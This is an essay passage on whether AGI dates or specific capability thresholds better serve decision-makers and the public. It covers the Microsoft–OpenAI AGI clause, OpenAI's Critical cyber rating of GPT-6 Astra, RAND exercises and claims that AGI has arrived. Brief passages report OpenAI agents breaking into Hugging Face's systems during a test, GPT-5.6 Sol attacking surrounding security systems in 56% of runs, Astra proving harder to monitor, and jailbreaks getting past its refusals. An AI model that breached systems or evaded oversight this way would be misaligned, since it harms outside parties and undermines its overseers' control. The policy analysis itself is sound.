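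Progress has still been faster than Redwood Research expected. It expected December 2026 to look roughly like the March 2026 marker, with AI doing almost a day's work at a time. It had said that if the year fell between its forecast and Anthropic's timeline, it would move its dates earlier and Anthropic should probably move its dates later. Someone who checked only whether powerful AI had arrived would have no reason yet to revise either forecast.

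Dario Amodei also made a more specific prediction in March 2025, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. That autumn, Redwood Research judged that the 90% prediction hadn't come true. Anthropic reached 90% for its own code in September 2026, a year late. Even an accurate forecast would have been little guide to how much AI helps, because Anthropic's staff had reported working only 20% to 40% faster when AI was probably already writing most of their code.

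Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI remains open until July 2027, but it will probably fail. Within about half a year, AI would have to go from leading a quarter of one company's research to doing virtually all of it, or take over most remote work elsewhere. How much a failure should count against Anthropic depends on how confident the company was, and its statements differ. One says "we expect" powerful AI by early 2027. The document it sent to the White House says only that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Elsewhere, the same document says that powerful AI will exist before the administration ends in January 2029.

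Redwood Research assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%, in which case a miss would be unsurprising. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has since given odds for a related event, AI building its own successor with no human involvement. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that he put the chance at about 30% by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028.

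## Which framing gives decision-makers a usable trigger

People can make a decision depend on AI progress without forecasting it. They agree in advance to take a certain action, such as ending a payment or restricting access to a model, if a certain event happens. This works only if they can tell when the event has happened. AI companies have tried using both AGI and specific abilities as triggers.

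### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft and OpenAI have been partners since 2019, and their agreement used to include a clause about AGI. According to the essay *Why there is no AGI*, OpenAI's board could declare on its own that the company had achieved AGI and then withdraw Microsoft's rights to its technology. The two companies therefore had opposite interests in what counted as AGI, because a declaration would free OpenAI from its obligations and end Microsoft's rights to technology it had paid for.

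In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI changed their contract to require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI (Microsoft, 2025). This protected Microsoft from a self-interested ruling by OpenAI's board, but the experts would still have had to decide what AGI was. The announcement didn't give the contract's definition.

Another part of the same agreement used a much clearer threshold. Microsoft could now try to build AGI itself, but if it used OpenAI's technology before anyone had declared AGI, it had to keep its models within a limit on computing power. Sarma and colleagues say such limits are comparatively easy to observe but crude, because the same computing power can produce very different abilities and companies may design models to stay just within the limit.

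In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed. Two months later, they announced another amendment, under which OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's statement doesn't mention AGI, but the blogger Willison (2026) and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) both took that phrase to mean the AGI clause was gone.

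| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | Until AGI | Ended |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |

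The fixed date of 2032 that some commentators say replaced the clause was already in the October agreement, which had let Microsoft keep its license after AGI. The new date in April was for the payments.

The companies had reasons to drop the clause other than the difficulty of defining AGI. Siegler, in *Microsoft Claws Away 'The Clause' as OpenAI Claws Back Some Independence*, argues that the purpose of the amendment was to let OpenAI sell its models through Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion in the company. A vague threshold can also be very useful to whoever has the right to decide when it has been crossed, and Siegler thinks the clause had given OpenAI power over Microsoft.

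The clause was much less useful for planning, because neither company could know how long the payments would last. Each amendment made less of the agreement depend on AGI. Fixed dates are easier to plan around, but they don't change with the technology. If OpenAI's models become far more valuable in 2028 than either company expected, the payments will still end in 2030 or when they reach the cap.

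### How safety thresholds work

AI companies also use triggers, called safety thresholds, to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. A developer chooses an ability that could cause severe harm, specifies what level of it would be dangerous, tests its models, and says it will strengthen its safeguards if a model reaches that level. Sarma and colleagues cite OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as examples of policies based on these thresholds.

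None of this requires the model to be generally intelligent. The companies' lists overlap with the three abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues told governments to watch. For example, Anthropic's policy has treated autonomous AI research as a reason for stronger safeguards.

OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, well before its models came close to the dangerous levels. It rates abilities as High or, above that, Critical. A model has Critical cyber ability if it meets either of these conditions:

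- It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develop working ways to exploit them, at every level of severity and without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-protected targets from start to finish when someone gives it only a general goal.

These conditions are much more specific than any definition of AGI, but somebody still has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well protected they must be.

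### The decision on GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on tests from the previous few days. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring Astra wherever it acted as an agent.

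OpenAI did all this before it knew whether Astra had crossed the threshold. On September 1 it rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to get that rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

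Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. When the browser opened a file Astra had prepared, the attack broke out of the browser's protected area and ran commands on the computer. Astra also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

One browser and one operating system are arguably not "many" systems. OpenAI said it based its conclusion on all the evidence together, and given the doubt, it chose the more cautious rating. A company that wanted to avoid that rating could have used the same vague wording to argue that its model had not reached the threshold.

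Because of the rating, OpenAI limited who could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. It released the model on September 3, but the version for ordinary customers refuses such work. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that companies approved for OpenAI's cybersecurity program, Daybreak, can use the model for common defensive tasks but not to develop exploits. A small group of testers got the advanced functions first. When OpenAI tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden hacking help, though, the model refused 91.5% of the requests, so about one in twelve got past this first layer of protection.

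OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He did not tie the claim to a test or a new safeguard. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) notes that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work, although the company's charter defines AGI by such work.

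When a reporter asked Brockman whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). A formal declaration could have cost Microsoft a great deal of money a year earlier, but by September 2026 it would have changed nothing in the two companies' published terms.

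This comparison is a little unfair to the threshold framing. The cyber rating had consequences because OpenAI had specified them nearly three years earlier, and OpenAI could do the same for AGI. For example, it might promise to let outside inspectors into its offices once it had built AGI. But somebody would then have to decide when that had happened, and a company that didn't want inspectors could deny that it had literally built AGI.

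### Where specific triggers fail

Tests often can't show that a model is safe. Suppose a model can break into a certain kind of system one time in ten. It would fail all 20 independent tests about 12% of the time, because 0.9²⁰ is about 0.12. An attacker who could run it 50 times would have a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Developers can run more tests, but the tests also have to be hard enough, and Astra had already reached the maximum score on ExploitBench.

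OpenAI deals with this by acting when it can't rule out that a model has reached the dangerous level. This is sensible, but as models improve and tests become too easy, developers will be able to rule out less, so they will restrict some models that aren't dangerous. OpenAI already expects Astra's safeguards to inconvenience legitimate users more than it would like, and says they may sometimes block work unrelated to cybersecurity.

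A trigger also can't respond to a danger that isn't on the list. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. Its thresholds measured what a model could do, but this incident also depended on what the agents chose to do and how well OpenAI had confined them. In a test designed after the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated only High, tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56% of the time when it ran without the usual safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed an approach beyond its current framework and promised to revise that framework.

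When OpenAI tested whether Astra could escape oversight, it found the model harder to monitor than earlier ones and called the change serious. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that OpenAI would hold back from building larger models if monitoring got worse "beyond a certain level", but he didn't say what level. Until OpenAI publishes one, outsiders can't tell whether it has kept this promise.

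Preparing for AGI might make decision-makers readier for surprises, because AGI could bring almost any kind of danger. A government that hired good AI experts and gave them access to new models could use those experts against a threat nobody had predicted. This advantage of thinking about AI as a whole supports broad preparation more than making a particular action wait for AGI.

Finally, companies can rewrite their commitments. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It might therefore pause for one model but not for a later one that scored the same on a test of dangerous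 capabilities, because a rival had caught up in the meantime.

A reasonable argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may only let less careful ones get ahead. But the change means the public can no longer predict what Anthropic will do from a test result alone. OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to change the AGI clause, whereas a company can change its own safety policy whenever it likes. Governments could make safety thresholds harder to rewrite by putting them into law.

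### RAND's exercises and the triggers it proposes

RAND has tested how officials and experts might respond if someone claimed to have built AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which participants advised the US president. In the scenario, participants first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on building AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American AI company had crossed a performance threshold that it said was AGI and wanted direct government support.

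Participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if the government had to bypass its normal procedures. Those who worried more about AI's dangers to humanity were more willing to give up some of America's lead and seek an understanding with China. The exercises don't show whether the definition or the recommendation came first. Some participants may have favored an aggressive response from the start and chosen a definition of AGI that justified it.

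The participants also had to judge whether the company's claim was true, and they wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly. An official who hears "we have AGI" needs to know what the system can do before deciding anything. If the company had said its system could break into most power stations, the official would at least know which operators to call first.

A later set of exercises began with a specific danger instead. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario, run with 119 participants, in which an AI-generated virus escaped by accident and caused a pandemic. The participants could discuss how to respond without first agreeing whether the AI was AGI.

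In a report for RAND, Sarma and colleagues propose two triggers for abandoning plans that assume AGI is far away. The first is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. By its own figures, Anthropic was about halfway there in August. The second is AI completing several-week software projects without human help. Whether this has already happened depends on which projects count and how often the AI has to succeed, so a usable trigger would have to specify both.

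Sarma and colleagues want these triggers to make planners reconsider their assumptions, and warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. They think the right threshold is too hard to specify in advance, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests that were supposed to last for years, and no single achievement of this kind changed policy dramatically.

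This is good advice for a government deciding how to treat a whole industry, but a trigger that only calls for a meeting is easy to ignore. For a single dangerous model, a promise to act is more useful, because the company will be under pressure to release the model when it has to decide. OpenAI's response to Astra combined the two approaches. Its framework required stronger safeguards at the Critical level, and its staff worked out most of the details over the following weeks.

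### Decisions that need a date

A trigger is useful only if it gives people enough time to respond. OpenAI could restrict Astra within weeks, so it could wait for the test results. A government that needs four years to set up a retraining program would start too late if its trigger came only two years before people lose their jobs.

Sarma and colleagues suggest matching each decision to a different kind of evidence. Governments should base security measures on what AI can do, because a dangerous model can cause harm before it goes on sale. They can base help for workers on what happens to jobs and wages. They should support research and train AI experts continuously, regardless of the forecasts.

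For security, Sarma and colleagues advise assuming that AI will arrive at the early end of the plausible range, because building a testing laboratory too soon does much less harm than being unprepared for a dangerous model. They don't apply this to every precaution. Rules introduced too early can keep small companies out of the market or stop useful research, and these losses are hard to see because nobody can count the inventions people never attempted.

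A government has to start preparing to help workers before it sees mass layoffs, because funding unemployment insurance and adding places on retraining courses takes years of legislation and administration. It can decide later how much help to give, but it needs a rough forecast to decide how much capacity to build.

Long-term research has a similar problem. A funder can support research all the time and still have to choose between quick projects and slow ones. Suppose a short project would finish by the end of 2030 and a long one by the end of 2039. The long one would be twice as valuable, but both would be worthless if AGI arrived first. The forecasts that AI Digest collected in June put the chance of AGI at 57% before 2031 and 77% before 2040:

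value of the short project = 1 × (1 − 0.57) = 0.43

value of the long project = 2 × (1 − 0.77) = 0.46

The two projects are almost equally good. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave AGI only about a 40% chance by 2050. On that forecast, the long project is worth at least 1.2 and the short one at most 1, so the funder should choose the long one. An overall forecast of when AGI will arrive changes this decision, and no trigger could replace it, because the funder would have committed the money before AI reached the milestone.

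The two forecasts define AGI differently, so the funder also has to ask what kind of AI would make its project pointless. A study of how to supervise AI researchers might become useless as soon as AI can do it better, long before AI matches professionals in every office job. In that case, a forecast of when AI research will be automated would be more useful to the funder than a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

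Education depends more on a general forecast. Sarma and colleagues say that education policy can follow observable economic effects, which works for short training such as a six-month bookkeeping course. But a child who starts school at six in 2027 will leave at eighteen in 2039, and nobody knows which job she will want. A rough forecast of how much paid work AI will be able to do by 2039 might help her teachers, while a separate forecast for each occupation would not help them much.

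A forecast date for AGI wouldn't tell an education minister what to teach. Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers make little use of forecasts partly because a forecast doesn't show how their choices would change the outcome. A minister who was unsure whether AGI would arrive by 2035 could still favor shorter qualifications that people can add to later over ones that take ten years to become worthwhile.

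## How each framing shapes public expectations

Most people never read the definition behind a forecast. They hear that AGI will arrive in a certain year, or that a new model has beaten a test they know nothing about. In September 2026, two of the most prominent people in the AI industry said that AGI was already here, and the replies showed how an audience might react to such news.

### What Brockman and Huang said

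When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally thought AGI had arrived. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, quotes him: "I think we're there." He was less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold".

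Brockman had come closer to naming a test in the spring, in interviews about OpenAI's plans. Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, quotes him as saying that text models were "going to go to AGI". According to R&D World, he thought AI was "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI to still be uneven but able to do almost any intellectual task people use a computer for. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well an AI operates a computer, so it may not meet even that standard. A person might fail some of the tasks too, though.

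Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that days before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and "an irrelevant marketing term".

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was blunter. The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* quotes his full post on X, in which he wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, that getting from ChatGPT to Astra had taken four years, and that "AGI has arrived". He congratulated OpenAI and said another 400,000 chips were coming, but he gave no test for AGI either. Revell (2026) put the claim in the headline, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, where most readers would have seen it without a definition.

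It was Huang's second such declaration of the year, as TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out. In the spring he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AI had already reached AGI. R&D World describes the modest standard he used that time, an AI agent that makes an app worth a billion dollars before people lose interest in it. He also put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%.

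Between the two declarations, Huang told investors that AI had reached AGI "for many tasks" and that such milestones were "kind of senseless at this point". TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter* reports that he wanted people to ask instead whether AI was doing useful work and making money. Someone who followed only Huang would have heard him declare AGI's arrival twice in about six months and dismiss the milestone in between.

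### Whether everyone would recognize the moment

OpenAI's founders once expected a moment that everyone would agree was AGI. "It hasn't played out like that at all," Brockman told Stratechery.

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, replied within a week in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper observes that neither man specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. It lists many that they have proposed, from Alan Turing's imitation game to having a robot make coffee, and Astra has taken only some of them.

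The ARC Prize Foundation was just as cautious, although it found that Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of the levels in the foundation's ARC-AGI-3 games. It said that even a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI, because the games measure only how efficiently an AI learns new skills.

For *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, in Scientific American, Musser interviewed three researchers. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models because people could ask them to do almost anything, even though the models were barely articulate. He treats breadth as separate from skill. For example, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while an early chatbot was general but not very good.

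Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, thinks AGI does not exist yet. He thinks a truly intelligent machine would learn better than people do from far less reading, whereas current models take in most of the internet. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularize the term AGI, had been using Astra and found that it did only what he could do himself, but faster. He thinks it lacks a creative spark.

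The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also disputed Huang's claim. He cited ten varied tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed earlier. They would count success at eight of the tasks as strong evidence of generality.

| Who | When AI reached AGI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas | With the first large language models | They could attempt an open-ended range of tasks |
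| Huang, in the spring | Before spring 2026 | An AI agent could make a briefly valuable app |
| Brockman | At about the time of Astra | Personal judgment |
| Marcus | Not yet | AI should first do at least eight of ten set tasks |
| Bach | Not yet | AI should learn from far less material |

People may come to agree that AGI exists, but they will probably not agree on when it arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted roughly this. Someone who holds the old belief could reply that Astra isn't AGI and that real AGI will be obvious. That might be true for Marcus, since a later model could complete his tasks. It is less likely for Bach, because a more capable model that had read even more would be further from what he is looking for. Agüera y Arcas puts the moment in the past, so he can't join everyone else in recognizing it later.

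The public also has to work out which system an announcement is about. Within days of Astra's launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society points out that a more capable, unreleased model produced the proof, and Astra helped check it. Someone who skimmed both stories could credit Astra with the unreleased model's abilities.

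### What a date does to an audience

A single date is easy to remember, and people can count down to it. Musser recalls that HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, went into operation on January 12, 1992, and that Skynet, in the early *Terminator* films, became "a new order of intelligence" on August 29, 1997. TechRadar jokes about Skynet repeatedly missing its dates. Real forecasters rarely name a day, but a median year can become a deadline when a headline writer leaves out the probability.

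When the year passes, people may decide that the forecaster was wrong about everything. Suppose one forecaster gives a 60% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 and another gives 10%. A reader thinks each is equally likely to have the right view. If 2030 ends without AGI, the first forecaster had given that result a 40% chance and the second had given it 90%. The reader's confidence in the first forecaster should fall to:

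0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.9) = 31%

That is a real drop from 50%, but not a refutation. A reader who heard only "AGI by 2030" could not make this calculation and might dismiss the first forecaster altogether.

Repeated misses do more damage, and they should. Marcus told an audience at the Royal Society in October 2025 that he had heard for 25 years that researchers would solve AI's problems "next year". He also said Altman had spent three years building up expectations for GPT-5, which turned out to be "just okay". This criticism is fair when applied to people who made confident promises, but not to a forecaster who sincerely gave a 20% chance, though the public may not distinguish between them.

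*AI 2027* had this problem when its dates changed. In January 2026, the Guardian reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. The article gave new dates of the early 2030s for AI that could write code on its own and 2034 for superintelligence. A reader who remembered only the year in the scenario's title could easily conclude that the forecast had slipped by seven years.

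The dates referred to different things:

| When the date appeared | Date | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | March 2027 | AI outperforms the best programmers, in one scenario |
| January 2026 | Early 2030s | AI codes on its own |
| January 2026 | 2034 | Superintelligence |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | Automated coder |
| August 2026 | November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2030 (Lifland) | Automated coder |
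| Late 2026 | Probably 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher, if nobody deliberately slows development |

The 2027 date was for a coding milestone in a story, while the 2034 date was a forecast for superintelligence, so the two are not directly comparable. The date for coding alone moved back by several years, which is still a substantial revision. The forecasters then moved their dates earlier again, and by late 2026 they gave 2027 for a harder milestone than coding.

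Someone who saw only the forecast years would have read 2027, then 2034, then 2027 again, and might reasonably have stopped listening. Naming the milestone each time would have reduced the confusion but not removed it, because Kokotajlo also changed how capable he thought an automated coder had to be. Revising forecasts makes them more accurate, even though it makes the forecaster look less steady.

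### Who gains from saying that AGI is here

In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that most definitions of AGI suit the financial arrangements of the people who write them. Their best example is a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI measured AGI by whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. Few people would guess that a company meant this when it said it had built AGI. A very popular product that did only one thing well could pass the test, while a system that could do everything might fail it because of cheap competitors.

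Hanna and Bender, a sociologist and a linguist, think the word "AGI" is harmful because it makes a program that is good at predicting text sound able to run social services or do science by itself. They cite Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who said there was no need to worry about AI's emissions because AGI would solve climate change. They also think the word gives politicians and investors an excuse to neglect present problems. They say promises of AGI helped motivate Stargate, OpenAI's huge data-center project, and the US House vote to stop states from regulating AI for ten years.

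Their examples show what powerful people have said, but not how many members of the public believed it or whether the House would have voted differently if nobody had mentioned AGI. This part of the critique argues for those effects without measuring them. Their description of chatbots as good at one thing is also hard to defend now that AI agents operate computers and break into other companies' systems. But their point about incentives doesn't depend on AI being weak, since a company can gain from calling its product AGI even if the product is excellent.

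TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* criticizes Huang's post for doubling as an advertisement for Nvidia's chips, since it gave the number of chips OpenAI had used and the much larger number to come. Huang's claim could still be true, but it is poor evidence because his interest in selling chips gave him a reason to make it whatever Astra could do.

A company can also have an incentive to say that AGI has not arrived, as Microsoft had under the old AGI clause in its agreement with OpenAI. Critics who have said for decades that language models won't lead to AGI also have reputations to protect.

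Companies can choose a framing to suit the audience. OpenAI's written announcement of Astra gave customers a long list of practical uses. But Brockman, OpenAI's president, talked to reporters about the "AGI era", and they mostly led their stories with AGI. Stratechery's interviewer was struck by how matter-of-fact the announcement was and asked whether presenting AI as a tool was a marketing decision. Brockman said the team spends a lot of time on such questions and wants to keep people in control of the technology.

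### When a forecast changes what happens

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about technology can lead people to act in ways that make it come true or keep it from coming true. Sarma and colleagues list this among the limitations of AGI forecasting.

The standard example is Moore's law. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a computer chip had been doubling every year and forecast that this would continue. Ten years later he changed the rate to every two years. Chipmakers began using his forecast as a schedule. A company that expected its rivals to double on time had to do the same or lose customers, and its equipment suppliers worked to the same deadline. The industry kept up the pace for decades partly because of these shared expectations.

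Expectations of AGI could similarly affect when it arrives, by changing investment. Marcus calls current spending on AI a trillion-dollar bet that AGI is close. If investors believe a forecast of AGI by 2030, companies can buy more chips, which may bring AGI sooner.

The effect might be smaller than it sounds. Effective computing power has been growing about 10.7-fold a year, by the measure Epoch AI used to correct Cotra's forecast. If optimism about AGI gave companies a one-off tenfold increase in computing power on top of this, they would reach any given amount earlier by:

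log(10) ÷ log(10.7) = 0.97 years

Doubling spending would save about three and a half months, assuming that computing power is what limits AI progress and that the extra money buys more chips rather than only raising their price. A forecast that attracted more money every year would have a larger effect.

Belief also can't overcome every obstacle. Marcus often points out that Moore's law "ran out", and he thinks the trends that AI companies rely on could stop too.

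A forecast can also prompt actions that make it wrong. The AI Futures Project's latest dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and the project hopes its warnings will be taken seriously. If the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 alarmed governments and they made companies wait for better safeguards, the milestone might not arrive until 2030. Newspapers could then report that the forecast had failed, even though many of its readers had wanted the delay.

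Moore's law predicted one measurable quantity, so it is closer to a capability forecast than to a date for AGI. Engineers could tell from it what they had to build next. "AGI by 2030" gives them a less definite target, although it may impress investors. Forecasts of specific abilities could have a stronger effect on research because developers can train directly for a named test, even if that does little to improve the ability people care about.

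### What people make of a list of abilities

Replacing the AGI date with separate forecasts would avoid some of these problems and create others. To begin with, most people don't know what the tests are. The AGI Society quotes these scores for Astra, among others:

| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% |
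| AutomationBench | 41.4% |

Astra's scores in mathematics and office automation can't be compared directly, because each test has its own difficulty and nobody has put them on a common scale. A reader might still conclude that Astra is more than twice as good at mathematics as at automating office work. A newspaper reader could also take 57.9% as either an excellent result or a failing grade.

Press reports can omit the conditions behind a score as easily as the definition of AGI. The Tribune's article, which came from a news agency, gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.9% and left out the lower result from the standard test software. The number looked precise, so readers had less reason to doubt it than to doubt a vague claim about AGI.

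Demonstrations are easier to understand. Axios describes a video in which Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while looking for food and booking a tennis court. But a company chooses its own demonstrations, and viewers don't learn how often the AI fails. The company also chooses which test results to publish, so incentives affect the capability framing too. TechRepublic noticed, for example, that OpenAI left its own measure of economically valuable work out of the launch materials.

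People can also dismiss each success as narrow. Musser writes that as programs learned to beat people at chess and Go, and then to hold conversations, the field kept redrawing the line between machines and people to keep the two apart. Each change was defensible, since a chess program can't do anything else. But someone who dismisses every result this way will never conclude that AI in general has improved. The threshold framing at least makes people consider what all the results show together.

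A public waiting for AGI could make the opposite mistake and treat a specialized success as unimportant, or overlook it entirely. Marcus's favorite AI is AlphaFold 3, a protein model that can't do unrelated tasks such as writing a sonnet. He says biologists everywhere know about it and many use it daily, and he suggests that "maybe we don't need AGI right now".

Frequent news of small milestones may hide how fast AI is improving. Suppose an AI can do tasks that take a person an hour, and the length of task it can do doubles every four months. Each news story reports a modest step, such as from one hour to two. After two years and six doublings, the AI can do tasks that take a person 64 hours. Someone who skimmed each story and forgot it could be surprised by this, even though every story was accurate.

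Brockman described something like this inside OpenAI. One of his engineers couldn't get AI to handle difficult low-level programming until a new version did the whole job from his design document. Brockman called this "slowly, slowly, slowly, all at once". A yearly article showing the whole trend would help outsiders more than a story about each new score.

### What surveys and experiments have measured

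In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked members of the public when AI would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person eight hours. Their median answer was 2037, seven years after the experts' date and about ten years after the date implied by METR's original trend.

The typical member of the public therefore didn't expect AI to do a day's work reliably any time soon, despite years of headlines about AGI. People may not have believed the headlines, or they may never have connected "AGI" with a particular amount of work. Few people have a view about 80% success on eight-hour tasks, so some may also have picked a year that felt comfortably distant.

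The Institute surveyed its panel before Brockman and Huang made their claims. If it asks the public the same question again, a large shift in the answers would suggest that people had changed their minds about what AI can do. It wouldn't show that the word "AGI" caused the shift, because Astra was also new and could have caused it.

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether the predicted date of advanced AI affects public opinion. They randomly assigned American adults to read that it would arrive by 2026, 2030 or 2060, then asked them about jobs and government policy. The date made little difference to support for measures such as retraining or a basic income. This counts against the idea that an early date is enough to make people demand action, though reading one short passage in a survey is very different from hearing the same prediction for years.

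That experiment varied the year, not the framing. Survey researchers have measured how wording affects the people who make forecasts, but not how it affects the people who read them. The claims that a countdown causes disappointment, that a revised date destroys trust, and that a stream of benchmark results leaves people unprepared rest on argument and examples.

Researchers could easily compare the two framings directly. They could tell one group that experts expect AGI by 2032, and give another group the same experts' dates for five familiar abilities, such as preparing a tax return or running a small shop. Both groups would then say what they expect AI to do by 2030 and whether they would change their plans. A few months later, the researchers could tell everyone that the experts had pushed their dates back by three years, and see which group lost more confidence in the experts.
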